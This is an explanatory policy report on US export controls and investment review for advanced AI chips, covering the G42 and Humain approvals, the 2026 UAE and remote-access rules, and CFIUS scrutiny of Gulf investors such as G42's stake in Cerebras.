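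The evidence suggests that G42 and Humain can each buy the equivalent of 35,000 chips, or 70,000 together. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) used the word "each" when reporting on a statement that Commerce had emailed to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) repeated the figure for each company the next day. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), published by the online law and security forum Just Security, also counts enough chips for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. This fits the figure of 35,000 each, since that many chips fill 486 racks, which need about 97 megawatts including cooling and other equipment.

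At $3 million a rack, each company's allowance would cost about $1.5 billion. Both allowances were small compared with the companies' plans. G42's 35,000 chips would use about half of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE if that figure covers the whole site, or about a third if it covers only the computing equipment. Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the approvals mattered mainly as a precedent, because they created a legal route for much larger orders. It also supported them on strategic grounds, arguing that American laboratories and cloud companies could serve Asia and Africa from approved sites in the Gulf, and that the new capacity would run on American rather than Chinese technology.

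Deliveries were slow. According to Just Security, Humain had received some Blackwell chips by December 2025, but only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42 before July 2026. Just Security links the delays to disagreements within the US government, where officials worried about the UAE's relationship with China and G42's reported ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

### Security conditions and investment pledges

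Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Its statement says BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests officials were still working out the details when they announced the decision.

The Middle East Institute, which supported the approvals, urged Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre companies could plan around them. It wanted common standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing technology leaks to restricted countries. It also asked for a set timetable between approval and delivery, because accelerators lose much of their value during delays. The 2024 programme shows that BIS could have published at least an outline of its security requirements without exposing any individual site's defences.

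The link between licences and investment is less official but fairly well attested. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Tom's Hardware reports that later licences will depend on how the Emirati investments progress, and Just Security says that Commerce reportedly approved G42's chips only after pressing the UAE to honour its pledges. Commerce's statement does not include such a condition, but the Emirati ambassador mentioned investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories when he welcomed the decision (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

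Security conditions on export licences can make it harder for a Chinese company to get hold of chips in Abu Dhabi, but requiring Emirati investment in American data centres cannot. If officials did hold back licences to speed up that investment, outsiders can learn little from the timing of an approval about how safe the chips will be.

### The July 2026 UAE rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of export-control country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and into A:5, the group for close allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

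That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for accelerators, because BIS was not enforcing it for A:5 countries, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE. An exporter can ship without a licence only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a list of approved recipients. The purchaser and any company that handles the chips in transit do not have to be on the list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Military, satellite and other sensitive goods | End date |
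|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | No licence, on conditions | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | No licence, on conditions | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | Not included | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | Not included | None |
| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not included, unless BIS adds them | None |

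State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies, so the state-owned MGX still needs licences. Anthropic is not on the list, although Microsoft can sell access to Anthropic's models from its own Emirati data centres.

The licence requirement for unlisted companies had an odd legal basis at first. As Mondaq points out, BIS rewrote the regulation only for the weaker category of data-centre chips. For the H100 and Blackwell category, BIS said in the rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing an existing worldwide requirement, which came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule removed that requirement and added one for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved recipients.

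Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. BIS considers national security, foreign policy and the company's record of compliance. It has not explained what an application should contain, according to the National Law Review. G42 and Core42 were the only Emirati companies BIS had approved when the rule came out.

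### G42's deadline

BIS says that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. It does not define the phrase, which might mean companies registered in the United States, headquartered there, or mostly owned by Americans. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which would also affect how Washington reviews its investments.

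Becoming a U.S. company may not be enough for G42. Under the regulation, the exemption ends on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 will need BIS to act either way. BIS could extend the exemption, add G42 to the list of American companies or approve an application.

The deadline applies to new shipments and does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received, so the company has a good reason to order early. The effect on Stargate UAE depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns them, further deliveries will need licences once its exemption lapses. If Oracle owns them, deliveries can continue without a licence, as long as G42 is not also an end user.

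### How free the access is

Just Security argues that the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, and that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says press coverage has overstated the change, because the exemptions require BIS to approve each recipient by name. The two accounts concern different buyers, and an ordinary Emirati cloud company still needs a licence, as it did before July.

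Just Security's description is largely fair for G42. The rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 can import before April 2027, or make the exemption conditional on a security plan, inspection schedule or regular reports. G42 may have given private undertakings, but the monitoring system it is testing is voluntary. In November 2025 G42 needed specific approval for 35,000 chips, but eight months later it could order ten times as many without approval, subject to NVIDIA's supply.

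Approval to receive chips without a licence does not override BIS's separate controls on dangerous uses and users, including the headquarters rule, so G42 still needs a licence to import accelerators on behalf of a Chinese company. BIS can also change the list quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. It adopted the July rule without either.

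The November rule addressed part of the criticism. Just Security had warned in July that the US would lose its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needed. BIS now requires a licence for accelerators going to any data centre, in the UAE or elsewhere, that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Being on the UAE list does not remove that requirement.

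However, the November rule did not restore the other conditions a licence could impose, such as standards for guarding the building or protecting a model's parameters from theft. The 2024 programme would have required G42 to describe its site security and cybersecurity before it received any chips.

The rule also treats neighbouring allies unequally, since Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs licences that the UAE's G42 does not. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for similar treatment. If they got it, BIS would have far fewer chances to impose conditions on chips going to the region.

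### The Trump family's business ties

The most serious criticism concerns possible conflicts of interest. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The November 2025 approval and the July 2026 rule both came after the purchase and benefited G42. Just Security says that this tie "may also have helped" the UAE win its new status, and that opaque deals have tied chip sales to what critics see as Trump's corruption.

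The order of events does not prove that the purchase influenced either decision. Commerce approved the same number of chips for Humain on the same day, which an Emirati investment does not explain, and G42 waited months for less than it had asked for. But the July rule favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia, and Just Security found that the Emiratis had apparently made no new security commitments in return. Even without proof of a bargain, the president had a conflict of interest, because his family had a business partner whose company stood to gain from his administration's decisions.

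The government has given other reasons. Commerce presented the 2025 approvals as a way to keep the United States dominant in AI. In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran, its role as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. On security, BIS pointed to the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the rule and argued that it would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

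The UAE did support the United States during the war, and it has good reason to protect its supply of American chips. But military cooperation does not show that G42 can keep Chinese users off its machines. If officials published a set of security conditions, outsiders could judge whether G42 meets them and more easily tell whether every company was held to the same standard.

The approval process now makes such a comparison difficult. BIS has to tell applicants whether they succeeded, and it publishes the names of the companies it adds to the list, but the rule does not require it to publish its reasons or name the companies it turns down.

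## Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies

A licence specifies who will hold the chips, but the holder can rent them out. Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a Blackwell chip anywhere could rent thousands of them in South-East Asia, and most of the industry believed that US law allowed it. The November 2026 remote-access rule brings large rentals into the licensing system.

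### Why renting was a gap

The EAR cover goods, software and technology that move from one country or holder to another. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, it receives none of these. Its engineers log in over the internet, send data and code to the servers, and get back a trained model or answers. The chips stay with the data centre that lawfully bought them.

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reason that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

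The advice mattered little while Chinese companies could buy the chips. Once BIS stopped those purchases, both at home and through foreign subsidiaries, renting became the obvious alternative. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, though it adds that some of the chips probably went on to China.

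The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have narrowed the gap earlier by attaching conditions on remote use to export licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that officials had reasons to hold back, since open cloud access let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept them as customers of American providers, and left the government with access it could withdraw later. The January 2026 BIS rule on H200 sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), did include such a condition, but it could not be applied to exports to Malaysia, which did not need a licence at that time.

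### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent from cloud providers. The providers do not disclose these figures and apparently do not share them with the US government either, according to the online essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the whole country's computing power only to within an order of magnitude, and attributes the uncertainty mainly to remote access and smuggling.

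Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rentals by the end of 2027 and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that is right, rentals would supply more than four times as much compute as smuggling, and tracking the location of chips would miss most of the problem. However, the institute favours tighter controls, and any such forecast has to guess at rentals that providers keep private.

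SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be roughly 540,000 Blackwell chips, at 200 kilowatts for each 72-chip rack. The estimate is hard to reconcile with IFP's forecast. If 1.5 gigawatts were only 7 per cent of the total, China would have more than 20 gigawatts of advanced compute, over ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The two organisations use different units and dates, but one of them may be far off, and smuggling may matter more than IFP's forecast implies.

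*Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent secured a deal worth $1.2 billion. At $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 15,000 chips for three years.

### The 12-million threshold

Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence to send accelerators to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

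| Chip | TPP per chip | Largest rental that stays within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 chips |
| Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips |
| Blackwell in GB200 racks | 40,000 | 4 racks (288 chips) |
| Blackwell B300 | 54,000 | 222 chips |

A tenant exceeds the limit with its fifth GB200 rack. Five racks cost about $15 million and draw about a megawatt with cooling. BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice the new limit each year without a licence. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the limit.

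A cluster of 334 B200s cannot train a frontier model. With 8-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation, it would complete about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's training run. But BIS also wanted to restrict the running of advanced models, and laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments that need far fewer chips than a final training run. A threshold high enough to catch only frontier training would not have covered that work.

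The threshold applies to the amount of computing capacity rented, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A Chinese company that rents 400 B200s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 300 for a year does not. Only capacity rented by restricted companies counts, so a gigawatt campus with one small Chinese tenant can stay below the threshold.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the control by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. Linked data centres are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The links can be digital or physical. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would treat those sites as one, and to consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the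 rest.

The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly, so it still applies when the company rents through a reseller in Singapore. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for" broadly in the rule's introduction. It includes renting to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or supplies models to one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns owners and lenders that this may affect their customer relationships even at sites in allied countries.

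### What the seller has to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and under the EAR "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller has to obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

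If a data centre refuses or is unable to provide this information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before shipping. Without this rule, a seller could protect itself by asking no questions, and a data centre could protect its Chinese customers by citing confidentiality. But data centres with poor records may lose their suppliers even if they are honest, and the rule does not stop others from handing over false records.

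Even when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies later would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also require a company, by letter, to get a licence for particular customers or destinations.

The duties apply to anyone who holds the chips, including American operators and operators that had no part in importing them. Oracle can add chips at its Indonesian site without a licence for the country, but it needs a licence to rent five racks there to a Chinese company.

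### The exclusion for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the computing serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on users' behaviour. Online shops and video apps rely on them. Anyone using the exclusion must report the arrangement to BIS.

The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrow. A Chinese video company could rent 10,000 chips in Brazil to choose which clips to show, but it would lose the exclusion if it used some of them to generate clips or to train a chatbot. BIS excluded recommender systems because it considers them less of a security threat. The limit will be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both kinds of work and BIS will depend mostly on what companies report.

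### The deadline for existing operators

Data centres that were renting computing power above the threshold to restricted companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also let suppliers finish shipments that were under way on 19 November, provided they arrive by 21 December.

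An operator that plans to expand cannot ignore the deadline, because it needs more American chips. The threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants and plans to use them until they wear out.

### The older rule and the half-of-a-site test

BIS's broad reading of its older headquarters rule adds a second test, which a rental meets if a restricted company uses more than half of the site's computing power. A rental can meet either test without meeting the other, as in these examples with B200 chips.

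| Chips at the site | Chips rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of site | Over the 12-million threshold? | Over half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 10.8 million | 75% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 400 | 14.4 million | 20% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 54 million | 75% | Yes | Yes |

The share of a site that a Chinese tenant rents may matter more than the threshold. BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, but under the older rule it presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. An operator whose Chinese tenant takes 60 per cent of the site would probably be less likely to get a licence than one whose much larger Chinese tenant takes 40 per cent.

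### Four cases

Suppose the data centres in these cases are in Germany, where American chips need no licence on account of the country.

In the first example, a software company from Shenzhen rents 200 B200s at a Frankfurt site that has 5,000. This amounts to 7.2 million TPP and 4 per cent of the site's total, so neither test requires a licence. That could change if another Chinese company rented 200 more, because WilmerHale reads the rule as counting all restricted companies' combined access, which would be 14.4 million TPP. An operator could argue for counting each customer separately because one passage in the rule's introduction refers to "an entity", but that would be risky.

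In the second case, the same company rents 200 chips in Frankfurt and 200 in Munich from one operator. If the operator runs the two sites as a single pool, the company can use 14.4 million TPP, and new shipments to the sites need a licence. If the operator keeps them separate, each site has 7.2 million TPP, and new shipments to them don't need a licence. A tenant could also rent from two unrelated operators and join the sites itself, using a method such as DiLoCo that works over slow connections. BIS's definition concerns how the data centres are networked, so this probably would not count as linking them, and the operators might not know about it.

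In the third example, a French company rents 1,000 B200s to train a chatbot for a bank in Shanghai. The tenant and the data centre are both European, but the computing is for a restricted company and totals 36 million TPP. A supplier that knows about the contract needs a licence. If the client were an online shop and the model only ranked its products, the recommender exclusion could apply.

The French company's position would be less clear if it had trained a model for its own use and later sold the Shanghai bank access to it. It would then be providing a model to a Chinese company, which BIS's wording covers. Taken literally, that wording might bring the whole training cluster under the control because of a single Chinese subscriber. BIS probably did not intend that, and companies can ask for clearer wording in their comments on the rule.

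In the fourth case, a Hangzhou group buys a Dutch start-up that has rented 2,000 B200s for a year. No chip has moved, but the data centre now provides 72 million TPP to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence to keep serving its tenant. The 90-day period does not apply, because it covers only services that restricted companies were receiving before the rule. The original supplier did nothing wrong if it did not know the sale was coming.

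Operators will want contracts that require tenants to report a change of ownership and allow the operator to suspend service. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS wants the ownership checks so that companies cannot escape the control through restructurings or spin-offs. A minority purchase is harder to judge because the licence requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents, while the checks also cover control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may treat a company as the ultimate parent because it has control, even without ownership.

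### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The dispute is over whether that power covers renting out a machine.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its case is good for new shipments, because a physical chip crosses a border and export rules have long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. For chips already in place, BIS relies on treating a change of use as a transfer. This also has some basis, because US export law already counts a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer.

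The argument is weakest for a data centre that keeps a Chinese tenant it had before 19 November. The operator has not shipped anything or changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in that case. That may explain why BIS threatens these operators with future export restrictions instead of an immediate penalty.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the bill has not become law. BIS had supported it, apparently because officials thought they needed new powers, and Congress described it as an expansion of authority. An opponent in court could therefore argue that BIS has taken a power it had asked Congress for and not received.

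BIS could reply that an agency may support a bill to remove doubt or to gain a wider power than it uses now. The new control requires a licence for the chip itself, whereas the bill targets cloud access to it. Neither argument is decisive. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first, but the AI Overwatch Act would also limit remote access to the most powerful chips.

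BIS's claim that the half-of-a-site test has applied since 2023 is the most vulnerable part of the rule. BIS can argue that its old cloud advice covered the rental service and not the earlier sale of the chips. However, it left that advice in place while data centres for Chinese customers were built across South-East Asia. National Law Review compares the new reading to a conjuring trick. A company that reports itself, as BIS has asked, gives the agency evidence of a breach it may never have committed, but it risks a heavier penalty if it stays silent and BIS is right.

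### Does the rule do too much or too little?

Critics who think the rule goes too far can point to its low threshold, its duty to investigate customers' customers, and the lost business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent 100,000 chips for nearly five years. The total does not separate delays from cancellations, and some delayed business may resume if BIS grants licences.

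Limiting cloud access also means losing the three advantages that the Carnegie Endowment found in leaving it open. The first, a view of Chinese companies' activities, is of little use if providers do not share their rental figures with the government. The second, market share, is a better argument, because a Chinese company that rents NVIDIA chips abroad pays for American technology and keeps its engineers writing software for that technology. The third is leverage, some of which Washington has used by issuing the rule, though it can still decide how many licences to grant.

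Those who want a stricter rule can begin with data centres inside the United States. Chips installed there are not exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few tools for limiting who rents them. A Chinese company can therefore rent 1,000 Blackwell chips in Virginia without the licence that the operator of a site in Johor would need. Congress could close this gap, but BIS cannot easily do so through export rules. US authorities can at least inspect the Virginia site and order it to stop, which they cannot do in Johor.

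BIS also chose to review applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, rather than presume denial. A sympathetic administration could approve most rentals without changing the rule. Chinese companies may also stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips from each of many unrelated operators, which would work poorly for training a large model but well for inference. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese laboratories may move training to China and do inference abroad.

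The rule is therefore likely to restrict large overseas training clusters more than Chinese companies' use of American chips in general. Its effect on training depends heavily on data centres checking their own paying customers.

### Responses since November

BIS has to administer a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the arrangement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Officials who did not want the rule may now decide the licence applications.

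Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal may explain the timing, but the House had voted to restrict remote access ten months earlier. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years.

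China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. On 17 November, days before Xi Jinping was due to host President Trump in Shenzhen, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. The two countries' trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. An obvious way for China to retaliate would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, which it had agreed to keep flowing while Washington held off on new technology restrictions.

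Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese model developers and help Chinese chipmakers. Shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 per cent on 17 November and those in Z.ai by 6.8 per cent, while the chip foundry SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, according to The Business Times.

Host governments are in a difficult position because their data centres must choose between Chinese tenants and American chips, and BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had announced its own disclosure rules for data centres the week before, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS will still need the data centres' customer records to apply the new control, because chip imports and power use do not identify the tenants.

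## National-security review of foreign investors and owners

Export licensing covers the transfer of chips, while investment review covers foreign ownership of companies. If an Abu Dhabi fund buys half of an American chip designer, no goods leave the United States and the purchase itself needs no export licence, but the fund may gain the power to direct the company and see its technology. If the same fund imports 10,000 Blackwell chips, it gains no say in how NVIDIA is run, so investment review does not apply.

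### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), set up in 1975, reviews foreign investors and owners in the US. By law it considers only national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. A minority stake can give control if it carries decisive votes. CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, provided the investor gets a board seat, non-public technical information or a part in important decisions. It can also review land deals near military bases, ports and other sensitive sites. The definition of critical technology draws heavily on the export-control lists, so it covers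 companies that design accelerators.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbour", which means CFIUS will not reopen it unless, for example, the companies misled officials or broke a condition. If they don't file, CFIUS can examine the deal years after completion. In 2025 it investigated 90 deals that companies had not reported to it, opened 62 formal inquiries and told nine parties to file, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*.

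The time limits come from CFIUS's own annual report for 2025:

| Step | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration (a short form) | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, or no conclusion |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days | Clearance, conditions, withdrawal or referral to the President |
| President's decision | 15 days | Prohibition, an order to sell, or no action |

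A full case can take 105 days, or 120 if CFIUS uses a rare 15-day extension. In practice it can take much longer, because the clock starts only when officials accept the notice, and companies that run out of time can withdraw it and file again.

CFIUS can attach conditions to a clearance. It can require a company to keep certain equipment in the United States, separate its networks from the investor's, appoint a security officer the government approves, or ask permission before the investor increases its stake. It can also have a trust hold the investor's voting rights. The government agencies that sign the agreements setting these conditions can inspect the company, demand audits and seek penalties.

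None of this applies to a site wholly abroad. If a Chinese fund bought shares in Khazna, the owner of the Stargate UAE buildings, CFIUS could act only if Khazna had business in the United States, and its authority would mainly cover that business. A limited US connection can be enough. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case in which CFIUS flagged one German company's bid for another because the target had American operations and the bidder had a Chinese parent.

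CFIUS also has limited power over "greenfield" projects, which are built from scratch. A foreign fund that builds a new data centre in Texas has not bought an existing US business, so CFIUS can usually act only if the land is near a sensitive site. In February 2025 the Trump administration said it would seek wider powers over greenfield projects.

### G42 and Cerebras

Cerebras, a Californian company, makes AI accelerators, each from an entire silicon wafer. In 2024 G42 was its largest customer and agreed to buy $335 million of its shares, a stake of more than 5 per cent. The two companies notified CFIUS of the purchase.

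CFIUS keeps its concerns confidential, so the evidence of what officials feared comes from news reports. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), which carries a Reuters story, cites G42's former close ties to Huawei. The obvious worry is that a shareholder that also placed most of Cerebras's orders could press the company for technical details that might then reach China.

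Cerebras and G42 changed their deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. They argued that CFIUS then had no reason to review it, and in September 2024 they asked to withdraw their notice, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*. Cerebras had just filed for an IPO, which the unresolved review delayed. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had settled "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). That was six months after the withdrawal request, twice the 90 days the law allows for a review and investigation combined. Cerebras did not say in the announcement whether CFIUS had imposed conditions.

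After the clearance, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately and dropped its listing plans that October, according to Renaissance Capital (2025). It went public in May 2026, raising $5.6 billion.

Removing G42's votes did little to reduce Cerebras' commercial dependence on Abu Dhabi. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its listing prospectus, shows that G42's share of revenue fell from 85 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025. But MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that accounting rules treat as a related party of G42, supplied another 62 per cent in 2025, bringing their combined share to 86 per cent. A contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion should reduce that share.

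G42 could regain voting rights if it holds Cerebras' non-voting Class N shares, which convert into ordinary voting shares. A conversion might give CFIUS a new question to consider, though the founders and other holders of a special class with 20 votes a share would have about 99 per cent of the votes.

Cerebras also needed export licences to send its machines to G42 and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, in the UAE. The licences require both Cerebras and its customers to guard against diversion, and the government can revoke them. They were separate from CFIUS's review, which dealt with G42's influence in California.

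### Microsoft and G42

CFIUS had no role when Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in April 2024, because an American company was buying into a foreign one. But the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the deal to push China out, according to New York Times reporting quoted in GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*.

US officials feared that Chinese equipment and partners inside G42 would give the Chinese government indirect access to American technology. In late 2023, G42 announced that it would drop Chinese technology suppliers and sell its Chinese investments, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, signed alongside Microsoft's investment in G42, then included promises on responsible AI and business integrity as well as security and export controls.

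Accounts differ on who holds G42 to these promises. CP24 says G42 had to sign a national-security agreement with the United States to get the investment cleared, while Microsoft (2024) describes a contract between itself and G42. If Microsoft's description is right, the name "Intergovernmental" is misleading. Federal agencies could act directly if G42 broke a CFIUS national-security agreement, but a breach of the contract would first be for Microsoft to pursue, and Microsoft is a shareholder that wants G42 to grow.

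The US government also had leverage over G42 because it could refuse to approve chip exports to it. The assurances probably helped G42 win its chip approval in November 2025, but they did not end officials' doubts about its ties to Huawei. Microsoft's board seat gives it a better view of G42 than an outside regulator would have, but also a reason to defend G42 in Washington.

### Gulf money in American laboratories and data centres

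The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, or about $140 billion a year. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, a year's investment would pay for fewer than four one-gigawatt data centres, and the pledge also covers other industries. The pledge is a political promise, and each purchase must still pass any review that applies.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi state company that backed the original Stargate, is the emirate's main vehicle for AI investment. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and wants more than $100 billion in assets. Emirati investors also hold stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

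A small stake in a laboratory can fall outside CFIUS's remit if the investor gets no board seat, no technical information and no say in decisions. BIS may have accidentally narrowed that remit in November when it removed the export control on model weights, because CFIUS takes much of its list of critical technologies from the export controls. A laboratory with millions of users would probably still fall within the remit because of the personal data it holds, so the practical effect may be small.

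Emirati buyers filed 61 notices with CFIUS from 2023 to 2025, 18 of them in 2025. Only Chinese buyers filed more, with 87, while Japanese buyers filed 60.

The administration wants to speed up deals like these. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, it promised closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and an easier path for investors from partner countries that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Under the resulting Known Investor Program, frequent filers would give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to notify. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists proposed criteria that include a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through ownership, staff and supply chains.

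Fitzgerald (2026) reported in September, in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, that the fast-track programme was still a pilot and should open in 2027. It will not formally shorten the legal deadlines. Any time saved will come from officials already knowing the investor, which should help a fund with a simple structure more than one with holdings in many countries. MGX would be an awkward case because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, also controls G42.

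### American money in Chinese AI

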